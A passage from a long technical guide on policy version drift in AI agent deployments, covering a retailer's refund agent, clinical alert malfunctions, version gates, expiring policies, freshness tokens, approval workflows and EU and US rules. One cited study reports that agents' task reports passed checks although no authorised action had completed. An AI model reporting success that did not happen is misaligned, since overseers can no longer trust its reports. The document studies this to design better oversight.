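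Wright and colleagues then graphed all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns by eye. The lead-test alert stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children of other ages had continued. The manual change log listed no edits to the rule since 2006. An automatic log showed that somebody had changed it, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct the order and dates of the changes. The researchers had to restore backup tapes from before and during the failure, which showed that somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status without filling in the values, so the rule could never be satisfied.

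The lead-test rule was a newer, broken version, whereas a stale instance runs an older one. The count showed that something had failed, but identifying the text that had been running required the saved copies. An auditor would likewise need the full text of versions 6 and 7 to infer from the refund agent's decisions which one it had been using.

The two faults that produced extra alerts brought complaints almost immediately, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted for years. Wright and colleagues also surveyed medical information officers, and 27 of the 29 who replied had seen at least one malfunction in their organisation. The sample wasn't representative, and people who had experienced such problems may have been more likely to reply.

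In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) later reported similar causes elsewhere, with failures recurring across organisations after changes to codes, software upgrades and transfers of rules between computing environments. Replacing a hospital's record system could involve all three.

Software can also search the counts for anomalies. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compares six statistical methods, all of which identified the known malfunctions in four decision-support systems. That is promising, but these methods could still raise too many false alarms for daily use.

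In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, by looking at how often staff overrode each one. Between January and June 2023, 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had stable counts, and the counts for the other three had risen sharply.

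To find sharp changes, they looked for points where an alert's frequency at least doubled or halved. That threshold keeps the number of investigations manageable, but it would probably have missed the early decline of the thyroid alert. Policy version drift can take even longer to show if the new rule affects only rare cases.

### Other reasons for a change in outcomes

One of the three Mayo Clinic alerts with rising overrides warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match an infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found that the alert's logic had no errors and hadn't changed during that period. But around that time, the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 and now required masks only around high-risk patients. A rule can fall behind practice in this way, or a change in practice can alter which cases trigger it, and you can't tell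 which from the number of overrides alone.

The amount of data can also change the alert rate. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined models that predict kidney injury, delirium and sepsis, with a fixed threshold for raising an alert. At one hospital, alerts became slightly more frequent over the years although the conditions did not, probably because patient records contained more observations. There was no such increase at a second hospital. Someone who monitored only alert rates might have concluded that the first hospital's threshold had changed.

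The refund test has the same weakness. If a courier strike in March delayed deliveries, an agent running version 7 might make so many exceptions that it granted half of the discriminating cases instead of 30%. Because the test can only choose between the two patterns it was given, with thresholds at 4.60 and −4.60 it would classify this up-to-date instance as stale about a quarter of the time, although the nominal risk of that error is 1%. The auditor should look at the grant rate as well as the test result. A rate near 50% fits neither version and needs another explanation.

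A new model from the provider could have a similar effect. The rates of 0.8 and 0.3 are for one model under two policies, and a different model might comply more or less often with both. If the provider changed the model at about the same time as the policy changed, the retailer would have to estimate the rates again.

Repeated requests invalidate the test. If one customer asks for the same refund five times and the agent agrees each time, the score reaches 4.90 from a single purchase. The auditor should count each purchase once and be equally careful with batches of nearly identical requests. Random outputs alone don't invalidate the test, because the two probabilities already allow for them.

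Comparing instances over the same period avoids many of these problems. If the retailer assigns requests to its 20 instances at random, a courier strike or a new model will affect all of them, and a stale instance will still stand out. This doesn't work if the twentieth instance serves a different country or type of customer, because its requests may differ. It also fails if all 20 instances missed the update. The retailer then has to rely on the grant rates it measured for each version beforehand, or on the drop in refunds that should have followed 1 March.

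## Blocking actions based on an outdated policy

An auditor can use logs to find a refund approved under an outdated policy, but by then the retailer has paid it. Four mechanisms can stop such a decision before it takes effect. The software can reread the policy before each decision, check the policy version when it acts, refuse to use a policy that nobody has renewed, or require a copy of the policy at least as recent as a particular change.

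All four checks verify which policy text the software gave the model. A refund model that receives version 7 but still follows version 6, which it learned in training, would pass all of them. To block the resulting payment, the payment code has to apply the 30-day limit itself.

### Rereading the policy before each decision

For the refund agent, rereading would work like this:

1. Read the date that governs the case, which is the date of the customer's request.
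2. Ask the policy register for the version in force on that date.
3. Put that text in the prompt and record its digest.
4. Let the model decide.

The twentieth instance would have received version 7 with its first request on 1 March, provided the lookup reached the register. If the lookup read from a local prompt cache instead, it would have returned the old text.

Rereading the policy makes every decision depend on a network connection. In *ACGreGate*, a framework for controlling access to data stored in several places, Weber and Bieniusa (2018) reject a central server for such checks as too slow, even when messages between machines take only about 10 milliseconds. That delay matters for a database that answers in a few milliseconds, but a customer waiting several seconds for a language model wouldn't notice it.

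A policy can also change after the agent reads it but before the payment is made. If the agent takes a minute over each request, about seven of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests are in progress at any moment. Version 7 wouldn't affect the seven in progress at midnight on 1 March, because it applies by request date, but a rule covering every payment made after midnight would. Weber and Bieniusa conclude that if reading the policy and acting on it are separate steps, no order of the two is safe. The software has to do both atomically, so that no other change can come between them.

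### Checking the version at the moment of action

A version gate puts the check where the action happens. It belongs in the software that carries out tool calls, so the model can't skip it:

1. The agent proposes a payment, with the version and digest of the policy behind it.
2. The gate looks up the version in force for that case.
3. If they match, the gate makes the payment and blocks any policy change until it has finished.
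4. If they differ, the gate stops the payment and sends the request back for a new decision.

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested rereading and a version gate with teams of language-model agents whose permissions had changed. Each condition had 240 evaluations, and the current policy authorised the action in 120 of them.

| Condition | Wrong actions, out of 240 | Authorised actions completed, out of 120 |
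|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | 120 | 0 |
| Policy reread | 1 | 120 |
| Policy reread, then version gate | 0 | 83 |

The system using the cached policy took 120 wrong actions and none of the 120 authorised ones. The rate of wrong actions was 50% because the test reversed permissions so that the old policy gave the wrong answer. This rate doesn't estimate how often cached policies cause errors in practice, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Versions 6 and 7 of the refund policy differ on 2% of requests, so a cached version 6 would cause wrong payments on at most that share.

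Adding the gate blocked the one remaining wrong action, but it also blocked 37 authorised ones. A proposal had to correctly reference the current policy version and the record of the information behind it, and only 170 of the 240 did. Most of the 37 were therefore probably blocked because of faulty references. At that rate, the gate is worth using only if one wrong action does more harm than blocking 37 authorised ones, though a single error is too little evidence to establish the ratio. The retailer could avoid many false blocks by having ordinary software attach the version and digest instead of having the model copy them.

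A separate set of 240 evaluations tested what happens after a gate rejects a stale proposal. Agents that wrote their proposals from the updated policy completed all 120 authorised actions, while agents that submitted stale proposals completed none. Agents in a third condition received a message identifying the mismatch and had one chance to write a new proposal, but they also completed none. About 79% of the proposals in that condition were valid, but none was correctly tied to the current version and its record.

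No wrong action went through in any of these three conditions, so counting violations would not have distinguished them. With the gate alone, the agents' reports also passed the task check every time, although no authorised action had gone through. A retailer that uses a gate should therefore count blocked requests that never reach a valid outcome. After a block, its software should discard the old proposal and start again from the current policy, because asking the agent to correct it may not work.

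### Policies that expire unless renewed

A policy copy can carry an expiry time, after which the software won't use it unless the register has renewed it. Software distributors use expiry against a similar problem. The Update Framework, a specification for delivering software updates securely, describes an "indefinite freeze attack", in which an attacker keeps sending a computer files it has already seen, so it never learns about new ones. Its *tuf spec* states that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, but it aims to stop the failure from going unnoticed. An expiry date on the file that describes the latest release prevents an attacker from presenting an old, genuinely signed version forever.

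An instance stuck on version 6 is like a frozen computer, though usually no attacker is involved. Suppose each copy of the refund policy is valid for an hour and every instance renews its copy every ten minutes. An instance that loses its connection just before version 7 takes effect could make about 21 stale decisions before it stops. If copies were valid for a day, it could make 500. But a shorter validity period makes the whole system more vulnerable to register failures. If the register fails for more than an hour, all 20 instances stop, and about 417 requests an hour go unanswered.

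A missed renewal can cause a safeguard against outdated software to block an update, as happened with Joomla, a program for running websites. In January 2025, a user reported that Joomla would not update from version 5.2.2 to 5.2.3 (Attila-SWE, 2025). According to the error message, the timestamp file on the update server had expired at 1:01 that morning.

Whoever renews a policy has to check that it is still in force. If a server automatically renews whatever policy it holds, and nobody has uploaded version 7, version 6 will never expire. A fixed end date in the file would avoid this, but when the retailer distributed version 6, it didn't know when version 7 would replace it.

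An expired copy can still be useful. In an example from VMware, a computer needs its expired timestamp file to verify the next update. The retailer likewise needs version 6 for requests made before 1 March, so expiry should limit which cases a version applies to without deleting its text.

### Tokens that demand a fresh enough copy

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the Google system that checks whether a person may view a video, open a document or use some other resource. At the time, it held more than 2 trillion permission entries, with copies in several dozen places around the world. It answered over 10 million queries a second, and 95% of checks took under 10 milliseconds. Local copies help make checks fast, but they can be out of date.

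The danger is what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from the people who can view a document, and Charlie then adds something to it. If Bob's request reaches a server that still has the old permissions, he can read text that Charlie wrote after Bob had lost access. Zanzibar prevents this with timestamps:

1. Alice removes Bob, and Zanzibar records the change at time $T_0$.
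2. Before saving Charlie's edit, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may make it. Zanzibar says yes and returns a later time, $T_1$. The service stores $T_1$ with the new text as a token.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the token with its query. Zanzibar has to answer from permissions as they stood at some time $T_2$ that is no earlier than $T_1$.

Together these steps guarantee that

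$$T_2 \geq T_1 > T_0,$$

so the permissions used for Bob's request include his removal. A server doesn't need the very latest permissions, only a copy at least as recent as the token, and many local copies will already meet that condition.

*Enforcing Causal Ordering in Distributed Systems* (Moshenko, 2021), a post from a company that sells a Zanzibar-based service, adds that the application must save the token and the content together. If Alice gives Dana access and nobody updates the document's token, a server with an older copy may still wrongly refuse Dana for a short time. The application can prevent this by storing a new token whenever it grants access, though this adds work for its database.

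The design also lets Bob see an unchanged document for a short time after his removal. Moshenko accepts this because Bob could have read or copied the same text earlier. That reasoning fails for refunds, since the retailer loses more money with every payment under version 6. The retailer would have to treat each request as new content and attach a token to it, such as "register entry 1042 or later" for requests made from 1 March. An instance whose copy ended at entry 1041 would have to update before deciding. The method would work equally well if version 7 were more lenient than version 6.

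The software that attaches the tokens has to receive the change first. If it is also out of date, it will require entry 1041, and a stale instance will pass. Still, the retailer would have to keep only one component up to date instead of 20 instances.

### Choosing the version in force

All these mechanisms depend on correctly identifying the version in force. Guda and colleagues' run-time procedure first discards unapproved versions, then those outside their effective period, and selects the highest remaining version number. If no version remains, or the selected file's digest is wrong, the software logs the failure and sends the case to a person. Before each tool call, a further check stops the case if its policy evidence is no longer valid. The procedure handles missing and altered files well because in either case the agent cannot continue without a valid rule.

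Selecting the highest version number works only if people number versions correctly. If a clerk enters version 7 as version 70, the procedure will pass over version 8 for as long as "version 70" remains valid. The Update Framework describes a deliberate form of this error, the "fast-forward attack", in which an attacker raises version numbers so far that genuine updates look old. Selecting the version with the latest effective date would avoid the problem, with the recording date used to break ties.

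Discarding unapproved versions first kept the consumer-credit lender's agent on its old policy. Guda and colleagues propose giving effective dates priority and sending affected cases to human review while a delivered replacement awaits approval. Their published code demonstrates this correction on synthetic data, so its effect on a live review team is unknown.

That effect depends on which cases count as "affected" and whether a successor counts before its effective date. In the earlier example, the late reviewer approves version 7 on 5 March, although it took effect on 1 March. We can also suppose that the file arrived on 3 February.

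| Cases sent to review | Period | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every request once the successor arrives | 3 February to 4 March | 300,000 |
| Every request once the successor should be in effect | 1 to 4 March | 40,000 |
| Only requests on which the two versions differ, once the successor should be in effect | 1 to 4 March | 800 |

The first reading would be a mistake, since version 6 was in force throughout February. The third is the most practical. The software would apply both versions to each request and hold the request only if they gave different results. This is easy for a numerical limit but less reliable for a prose manual, where a model has to interpret both texts.

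A review backlog can last longer than the delay that caused it. At the lender, about one case in five already went to a person, and review could take up to a week. Suppose the lender receives 100 cases a day, normally sends 20 to reviewers, and has enough staff to review 30. If an approval takes ten days and every case goes to review during that time, the backlog will reach 700 cases. Once normal service resumes, reviewers can clear only ten extra cases a day, so the backlog will take another 70 days to clear.

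Holding cases would take less work than reviewing them, because the software could rerun them automatically once the reviewer signs off on the new version. Some customers would still be worse off than under the outdated policy. The lender's outdated policy asked some applicants for an unnecessary identity check, which may have been less trouble than waiting a week for a reviewer.

Under the correction, the system never uses an unapproved document to decide a case, but the presence of one stops it from applying an approved document. Anyone who can add a file to the feed could therefore halt the retailer's refunds, by accident or on purpose.

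Whether this gives the document too much force depends on what the approval is for. At the lender, the compliance team had already changed the rule and the sign-off only controlled whether the new text entered the live system, so an unapproved file was good evidence that the old rule was out of date. If the reviewer instead decides whether the rule should change at all, an unapproved file is only a proposal and shouldn't stop anything. The retailer could tell these situations apart by letting a successor pause cases only if it has an effective date and a digital signature from the people with authority over the rule.

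### Approvals that become outdated while a case waits

Sending a case to a person can also cause drift because the facts or the rules can change before the person answers. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, studies approvals that become wrong between an agent's request and its action. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. An agent asks a manager to approve a one-credit payment. While it waits, another agent spends the last credit. If the software then acts on the manager's approval without rechecking the total, the team will have spent 11 credits.

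Peng built a prototype that can handle this by rechecking the budget just before paying, putting a hold on the budget so that competing requests wait, or reserving one credit and refusing competing requests immediately. In tests with simulated one-second approvals, rechecking prevented overspending but invalidated every pending approval, because the test always let a competing request use the budget first. Holds and reservations preserved every approval.

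They also slowed other work when the system was busy. With 64 teams, 18.0% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait under rechecking, 12.4% under reservations and 7.5% under holds. With eight teams or fewer, all three methods finished every unrelated transfer in time.

Peng also ran a scripted purchasing test without a language model. With Omnigent, an existing tool for governing agents, an average of 20.8 purchases per run needed approval, and the basis for 19.2 of those approvals no longer held when the purchase went through. With reservations, an average of 13.8 purchases per run needed approval, and the basis for every approval still held when the purchase went through.

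In these tests the budgets and stock changed while the rules stayed the same. A changed rule is easier to handle in one respect, because an old version doesn't run out. The retailer can in effect reserve version 6 for one customer's case without taking it away from another customer.

The policy should specify when a case keeps its starting version. This is reasonable when a revision changes the terms of a deal and the customer has already acted under the old ones. For example, it would be unfair to refuse the refund request of 27 February because the agent took three days to answer. Open cases should follow the new version when the revision exists to stop a harm they would add to. A bank can't finish a transfer to a newly sanctioned customer even if the transfer began the day before, and a retailer that has just closed a security hole shouldn't keep approving payments through it.

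Some policy revisions require only part of an approval to be redone. Suppose version 8 requires a photograph for any refund over $500 paid on or after 1 June, including refunds on open requests. A manager approves a $700 refund on 30 May, and the agent is ready to pay it on 2 June. A version gate should block the payment and request the photograph. The manager doesn't need to reconsider the rest, provided the approval records the policy version, its digest and the facts the manager saw.

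The retailer can also separate the rules from the software. A long task may finish on the release it started with, while a gate at the payment step applies the current rule. The retailer could set an age limit on cases so that they don't stay open under old rules for months. Peng notes that a system may expire old pending requests and require a new application.

### Stopping or continuing when freshness is uncertain

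If an instance can't reach the register, it has to stop or carry on with the last policy it received. Open Policy Agent and LaunchDarkly's software normally carry on. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops instead. Three, five or seven servers vote on each request for access to medical data. A server may vote only if its policy version and digest match the active policy, and access requires approval from a majority of all the servers. If too few can vote, the system denies the request.

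The old version stays in force until a majority of the servers have applied the new one. With five servers, three are enough. Until the other two catch up, all three have to vote in favour for anyone to get access, so losing one of them would block every request. The system is therefore most likely to stop just after a policy change. Weber and Bieniusa describe a similar problem in software that must keep every copy of a policy identical. If the network splits during a policy change, the application has to wait until the connection returns.

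A request denied for lack of votes may still have deserved approval. If the refund agent can't confirm its policy version, it should tell the customer that the decision is delayed and log the case as undecided. Logging a refusal could mislead the customer and would distort any later count of outcomes.

The choice between stopping and continuing can be put as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the rule has changed since the instance last confirmed it, $q$ the share of requests on which the versions differ, $w$ the cost of a wrong outcome and $d$ the cost of delaying one request. Continuing is cheaper on average if

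$$p\,q\,w < d.$$

Suppose the retailer changes its refund policy four times a year without notice, and the register is unreachable for an hour. The chance of a change in that hour is about 4 in 8,760, or 0.05%. If a change would affect 2% of requests and a wrong refund costs $80, the expected cost of continuing is less than a tenth of a cent per request. Continuing is justified if delaying a request would cost more than that.

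In the first hour of 1 March, $p$ is close to 1, because everyone knows that version 7 is due. Continuing during that hour costs about $1.60 per request, which may be more than a short delay would cost. The retailer could also hold only requests made 31 to 60 days after purchase and process the other 98% as usual. For this to work, each instance needs advance notice of the effective date and what will change, even if the new text hasn't arrived.

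The formula works less well when harm is hard to reverse or quantify. A sanctions check should stop payments, because money sent to a blocked customer may be gone within hours. In an emergency, giving a doctor access to a patient's record under yesterday's permissions may be better than denying it, but a request to export the same record can wait. The refund agent could offer store credit, which the retailer can adjust later, and hold the cash payment until it has confirmed the policy version.

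## Keeping policy and runtime in step across an organisation

Checks against the policy register can't detect a rule change that nobody has entered there, and they miss any copy of the policy that nobody thought to check. To avoid both problems, an organisation needs an agreed procedure and a person responsible for completing it.

### One rule change from adoption to closure

For version 7 of the refund policy, which cuts the refund window from 60 days to 30, the retailer's procedure might look like this:

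| Date | Step | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Adopt the change and name an owner | Head of customer service | Dated decision |
| 4 February | Enter the change in the policy register | Owner | Entry marked "awaiting approval" |
| 5–9 February | List every policy copy | Owner and the people who maintain the copies | List with a name beside each copy |
| 10–13 February | Turn the rule into code, prompts and help text | Engineers and writers, with legal staff | New texts and their digests |
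| 16–18 February | Test the new texts, mainly on discriminating cases | Engineers | Test results |
| 20 February | Approve | A reviewer from outside the team | Signature covering the digests |
| 23–27 February | Install version 7 without activating it | Engineers and vendors | Installation reports |
| 1 March | Activate | Software, at the set time | Activation time for each instance |
| 1–2 March | Check the running system and close the change | Owner | Logs and test answers |

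The owner stays responsible until the change closes. Someone from the business side is usually a better owner than an engineer, because the owner has to know when the rule becomes binding and notice if that date passes.

Under the register entry, version 7 starts at midnight New York time on 1 March, and the date of the customer's request determines which version applies. The entry also includes an end date for version 6, which stops the software from using that version indefinitely if version 7 is approved late. Instead, the software would find no valid version on 1 March and send all 10,000 daily requests to people, so the owner needs a warning well before then.

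The refund agent might have eight copies of the policy to update: the system prompt, the fallback prompt, the payment code, a feature flag, the flag's fallback value, the help page, the email templates and the script at an outside call centre. A search for "60 days" will find some of these but miss "two months" and anything a vendor holds. The list from the previous change is a better starting point. If the retailer trained its model on version 6 decisions, the model's weights belong on the list too. If retraining takes longer than four weeks, the payment code has to enforce the new limit until retraining is finished.

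Legal staff can check worked examples more easily than code. The examples might show that the agent pays on day 30 and refuses on day 31, and whether day 1 is the day after the order or the day after delivery. Engineers can use the same examples as tests. The reviewer's signature covers the digests of the tested texts, so any later edit needs a new approval. Installing version 7 in advance means nobody has to be at work at midnight on a Sunday to activate it.

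### Closing a change only on proof

It is tempting to close the change when engineers report that they have released version 7. But that report covers what they sent out, and an instance may be running something else. The owner should close the change only with evidence that:

1. Every instance on a separate list of running machines reports the digest of version 7.
2. Decision records from each instance show that digest for requests made on or after 1 March.
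3. With payments switched off, each instance pays an invented request made 12 days after purchase and refuses one made after 45.
4. Every other copy on the list matches its approved text, or its maintainer has removed it.

On 1 March, nineteen instances pass and the twentieth fails the first check. The change stays open, and the owner knows which machine to investigate. If the change had been closed on the basis of Friday's installation report, nobody would have had a particular reason to look.

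The same rule would have exposed the delay at the consumer-credit lender, because someone would have asked why the change was still open after its effective date.

This evidence is hard to get for some copies. A vendor may refuse to share logs, and a standby instance may make no decisions for months. In these cases the owner can send test requests, or keep the copy out of service until somebody can check it. Overdue changes can also pile up until people stop reading the list, so each one should go to a named manager. The proof covers only the day of the check, and somebody could restore an old backup a week later, so the regular comparison with the register has to continue.

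A small shop with one agent needs much less. Its register can be a dated text file, its list of copies may be two or three lines long, and its proof can be five test requests with the answers saved. If the shop gets 50 refund requests a day and the versions differ on 2% of them, a missed update costs about one wrong $80 refund a day. If one change in ten goes wrong and would otherwise go unnoticed for a month, the check saves an average of $240 per change. If the check takes an hour at $40 an hour, it would break even if only one change in 60 went wrong.

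The figures are guesses, but they suggest that the check is affordable. Independent approval is harder for a business with one employee. Rereading the text the next day is a weak substitute, but it is better than no review.

### Where hand-offs fail

Each team can do its own job properly and still leave the next one without information it needs. A legal team might announce that "the refund window will be 30 days from March" without saying whether earlier purchases keep the old window, so the product manager has to guess. If the manager then asks engineers to change only the system prompt, they may leave other copies of the rule out of date.

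The legal team also needs to know when a release is delayed, or it may go on believing that the new rule applies. Guda and colleagues note that current agent frameworks have no built-in way to synchronise policy versions with the life cycle of compliance documents. The lender's compliance team needed to hear that its revised document was still waiting for sign-off. If a change has a single owner and a shared record, every team can see which step is late.

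When an outside vendor is involved, the hand-off also depends on a contract. MidFirst Bank's misunderstanding about daily sanctions screening shows why the contract should specify what the vendor checks and how often. It should also set a deadline for installing each new policy version and require the vendor to provide evidence that the version is active and to notify the customer before changing the model.

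The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaches can lead to fines. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. It doesn't set a deadline for a vendor to install a customer's new policy, so the contract still needs to set one.

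### Careful sign-off and prompt activation

The lender had accepted the wait for sign-off as a deliberate control, but Guda and colleagues conclude that it created a compliance gap. Both views are reasonable, because sign-off keeps bad text out of the live system but doesn't settle which rule applies while the reviewer is deciding.

Dropping sign-off to save time would be a mistake, because an error in the policy text can do more harm than a delay. If somebody typed "3 days" instead of "30 days" in version 7, the agent could wrongly refuse thousands of customers a day, whereas a late version 7 would mean the wrong outcome for only about 200 requests a day.

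An organisation that sets its own effective date can usually avoid the conflict by getting approval first. The retailer's reviewer finished nine days early. If the reviewer had expected to finish on 5 March, four days late, the owner would have had three main options. The costs below assume an average refund of $80 and five minutes of work per reviewed case.

| Option | When it fits | Cost to the retailer | Main danger |
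|---|---|---|---|
| Move the effective date to 5 March | The organisation controls the date | About $64,000 in refunds that version 7 would refuse | Some people still expect the change on 1 March |
| Use an emergency approval | The rule can't wait, as with sanctions or a security hole | A quick review now and a full one later | A mistake could affect every request |
| Send discriminating cases to people | Software can identify the affected requests | About 67 hours of work on 800 cases | A backlog or hurried decisions |

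If the owner moves the date, the register has to show the new one, and staff and customers need to hear about it. Otherwise the agent will be running an outdated policy for four days. Human review looks cheapest for the refund window, provided the retailer has trained staff available.

An organisation needs to have a procedure for emergency rule changes in place before an emergency occurs. The procedure should specify who can invoke it, which reviewer is on call, which tests are compulsory and when a full review is due. If the full review is late, the software should send affected cases to a person rather than simply let the temporary rule expire, because expiry would bring back the rule it replaced.

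Sometimes the safest quick response is to switch off a tool, which requires no new text. For example, switching off the payment tool stops wrong refunds while the reviewer works. Guda and colleagues read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system have actual authority to halt it.

Human review works only for a limited number of cases. Reviewing all 10,000 daily requests by hand would take 833 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time staff. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that agents can produce more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer facing "a wall of context under time pressure" may approve requests without properly checking them.

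Reviewers can also apply outdated rules, as Facebook's moderators did. Before the lender introduced its agent, its reviewers worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so the reasons for a decision were not always clear from the records. Temporary reviewers therefore need the text of the new policy, the facts of the case and a form for recording which version they applied.

How long a change should take depends on the rule. AWS recommends reviewing prompt changes the same way as code changes. It says the aim isn't to slow teams down, but it sets no time limit. Software can pick up a new rule within seconds, but the work people have to do can take months, as it did when Facebook had to restore an exception its moderators had lost. An organisation could set its own limits, such as an hour for a security hole and no lag for a change announced weeks ahead.

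### What to do when drift is found

Suppose nobody checked the twentieth instance on 1 March, and an auditor discovers on the morning of 16 March that it is still running version 6. It has made about 7,500 stale decisions, about 150 of them on discriminating cases. At $80 each, the wrong refunds could total $12,000.

The retailer should stop sending requests to that instance but leave it running, because shutting it down would erase the prompt and rules in its memory. Engineers can save those, along with the status reports and decision records, before they restart it. They should also suspend automatic deletion of logs, since a 14-day archive would already have lost the records from 1 March. They shouldn't reverse the update on the other instances while they look for the cause, since a similar reversal made things worse at Knight Capital.

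The drift can't have started before version 7 took effect, but it may have started later, for example if the instance ran version 7 for a week before somebody restored an old backup. The auditor should look for the last decision made under version 7 and the first one after that made under version 6. If the records have a gap between the two, every decision made during the gap needs checking.

Replaying the 7,500 stale decisions identifies the 150 that may need a different outcome. An over-strict policy can also affect people who never received a decision. Some of the lender's applicants might have given up when the agent asked for the extra identity check, so the search for affected people should include abandoned applications as well as completed decisions.

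Staff should then decide each affected case again under the version that applied to it, even if a newer version has since replaced it. The next step depends on whether the error favoured the customer or the retailer. Customers who got refunds they weren't owed may already have spent the money, and recovering $80 from each could cost more than it brings in. *Moffatt* also shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The retailer should probably write off the $12,000.

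If the outdated rule had been too strict, the retailer should pay the wrongly refused customers without waiting for complaints, because it has the logs and they may not know that the rule changed. Some may also deserve compensation for costs the refusal caused. Whether the organisation must notify a regulator depends on its sector and the harm. At the lender, letters explaining unfavourable decisions went out within a week, so staff who discovered a problem quickly could have stopped and corrected any unsent letters.

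The original records should stay unchanged, with a link from each affected case to the new decision. Like the rule change, the incident should close only when logs and tests show that the correct version is running.

### What current rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) nor the main American banking guidance expressly requires each decision record to include a policy version. The AI Act has four articles on logs and monitoring for high-risk systems. They apply to providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. A company that builds its own agent can be both.

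| Article | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months |
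| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system after release, following a written plan |

A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a system that assesses creditworthiness is.

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires logs that make a system traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. As reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, these are the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. They don't include the policy version. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, according to a guide from the AAI Institute.

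Nobody can trace a credit refusal without knowing which rule applied. A provider might meet the traceability requirement by recording either the policy version or the full policy text with each decision. Either record would allow an auditor to detect drift.

A company that deletes its logs after six months may later be unable to show which policy it used. The EU's AI Office directly supervises certain systems, including many whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under the amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, the office has five years to act on an infringement, and if the infringement continues, the period starts only when it ends. Article 19, also reproduced by DATUREX, requires financial institutions to keep these logs with the documentation they already keep under financial services law.

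The amendment also delayed Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, published in March 2026, still gives August 2026, so anyone who copied that date into a compliance calendar needs to correct it.

Article 72 is in a chapter that the amendment didn't postpone, but it has little practical effect until the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

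Systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Changing a single limit in a policy probably wouldn't count, though replacing the model might. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Smaller companies get some relief, including being allowed to scale their quality management to their size, but they must still provide the required level of protection.

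Technical standards may eventually specify in more detail what to log. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had entered its enquiry stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the international text, mentions requirements for logging events but doesn't specify whether they include a policy version. The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

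The American banking guidance on model risk leaves out most of a typical agent. The OCC, a federal bank regulator, announced the guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and its definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. For an agent like the lender's, it covers neither the language model nor a simple program that checks the agent's decisions against a limit. It could still cover a statistical credit score that the agent uses.

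SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors may still criticise a bank for poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG, 2026). The regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

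The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, addresses AI agents directly in its 2026 oversight report. Guda and colleagues quote passages that recommend guardrails on agents' actions and hold firms responsible for decisions influenced by generative AI. These passages don't mention policy versions, but they make it hard for a broker to blame its software for following an outdated rule.

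An older American rule, Regulation B, may create a stronger reason to record the version. It implements the law against credit discrimination and requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. If the agent applied version 6 of a credit policy but the refusal letter gives reasons based on version 7, the letter may be wrong even if both versions would have led to a refusal. Logging the version would let the lender find such letters.

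In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular on how this duty applied to lenders using AI, and withdrew it in May 2025. The duty itself is in Regulation B and remains in force, so a lender would be wrong to delete the requirement from its agent's policy along with the reference to the circular.
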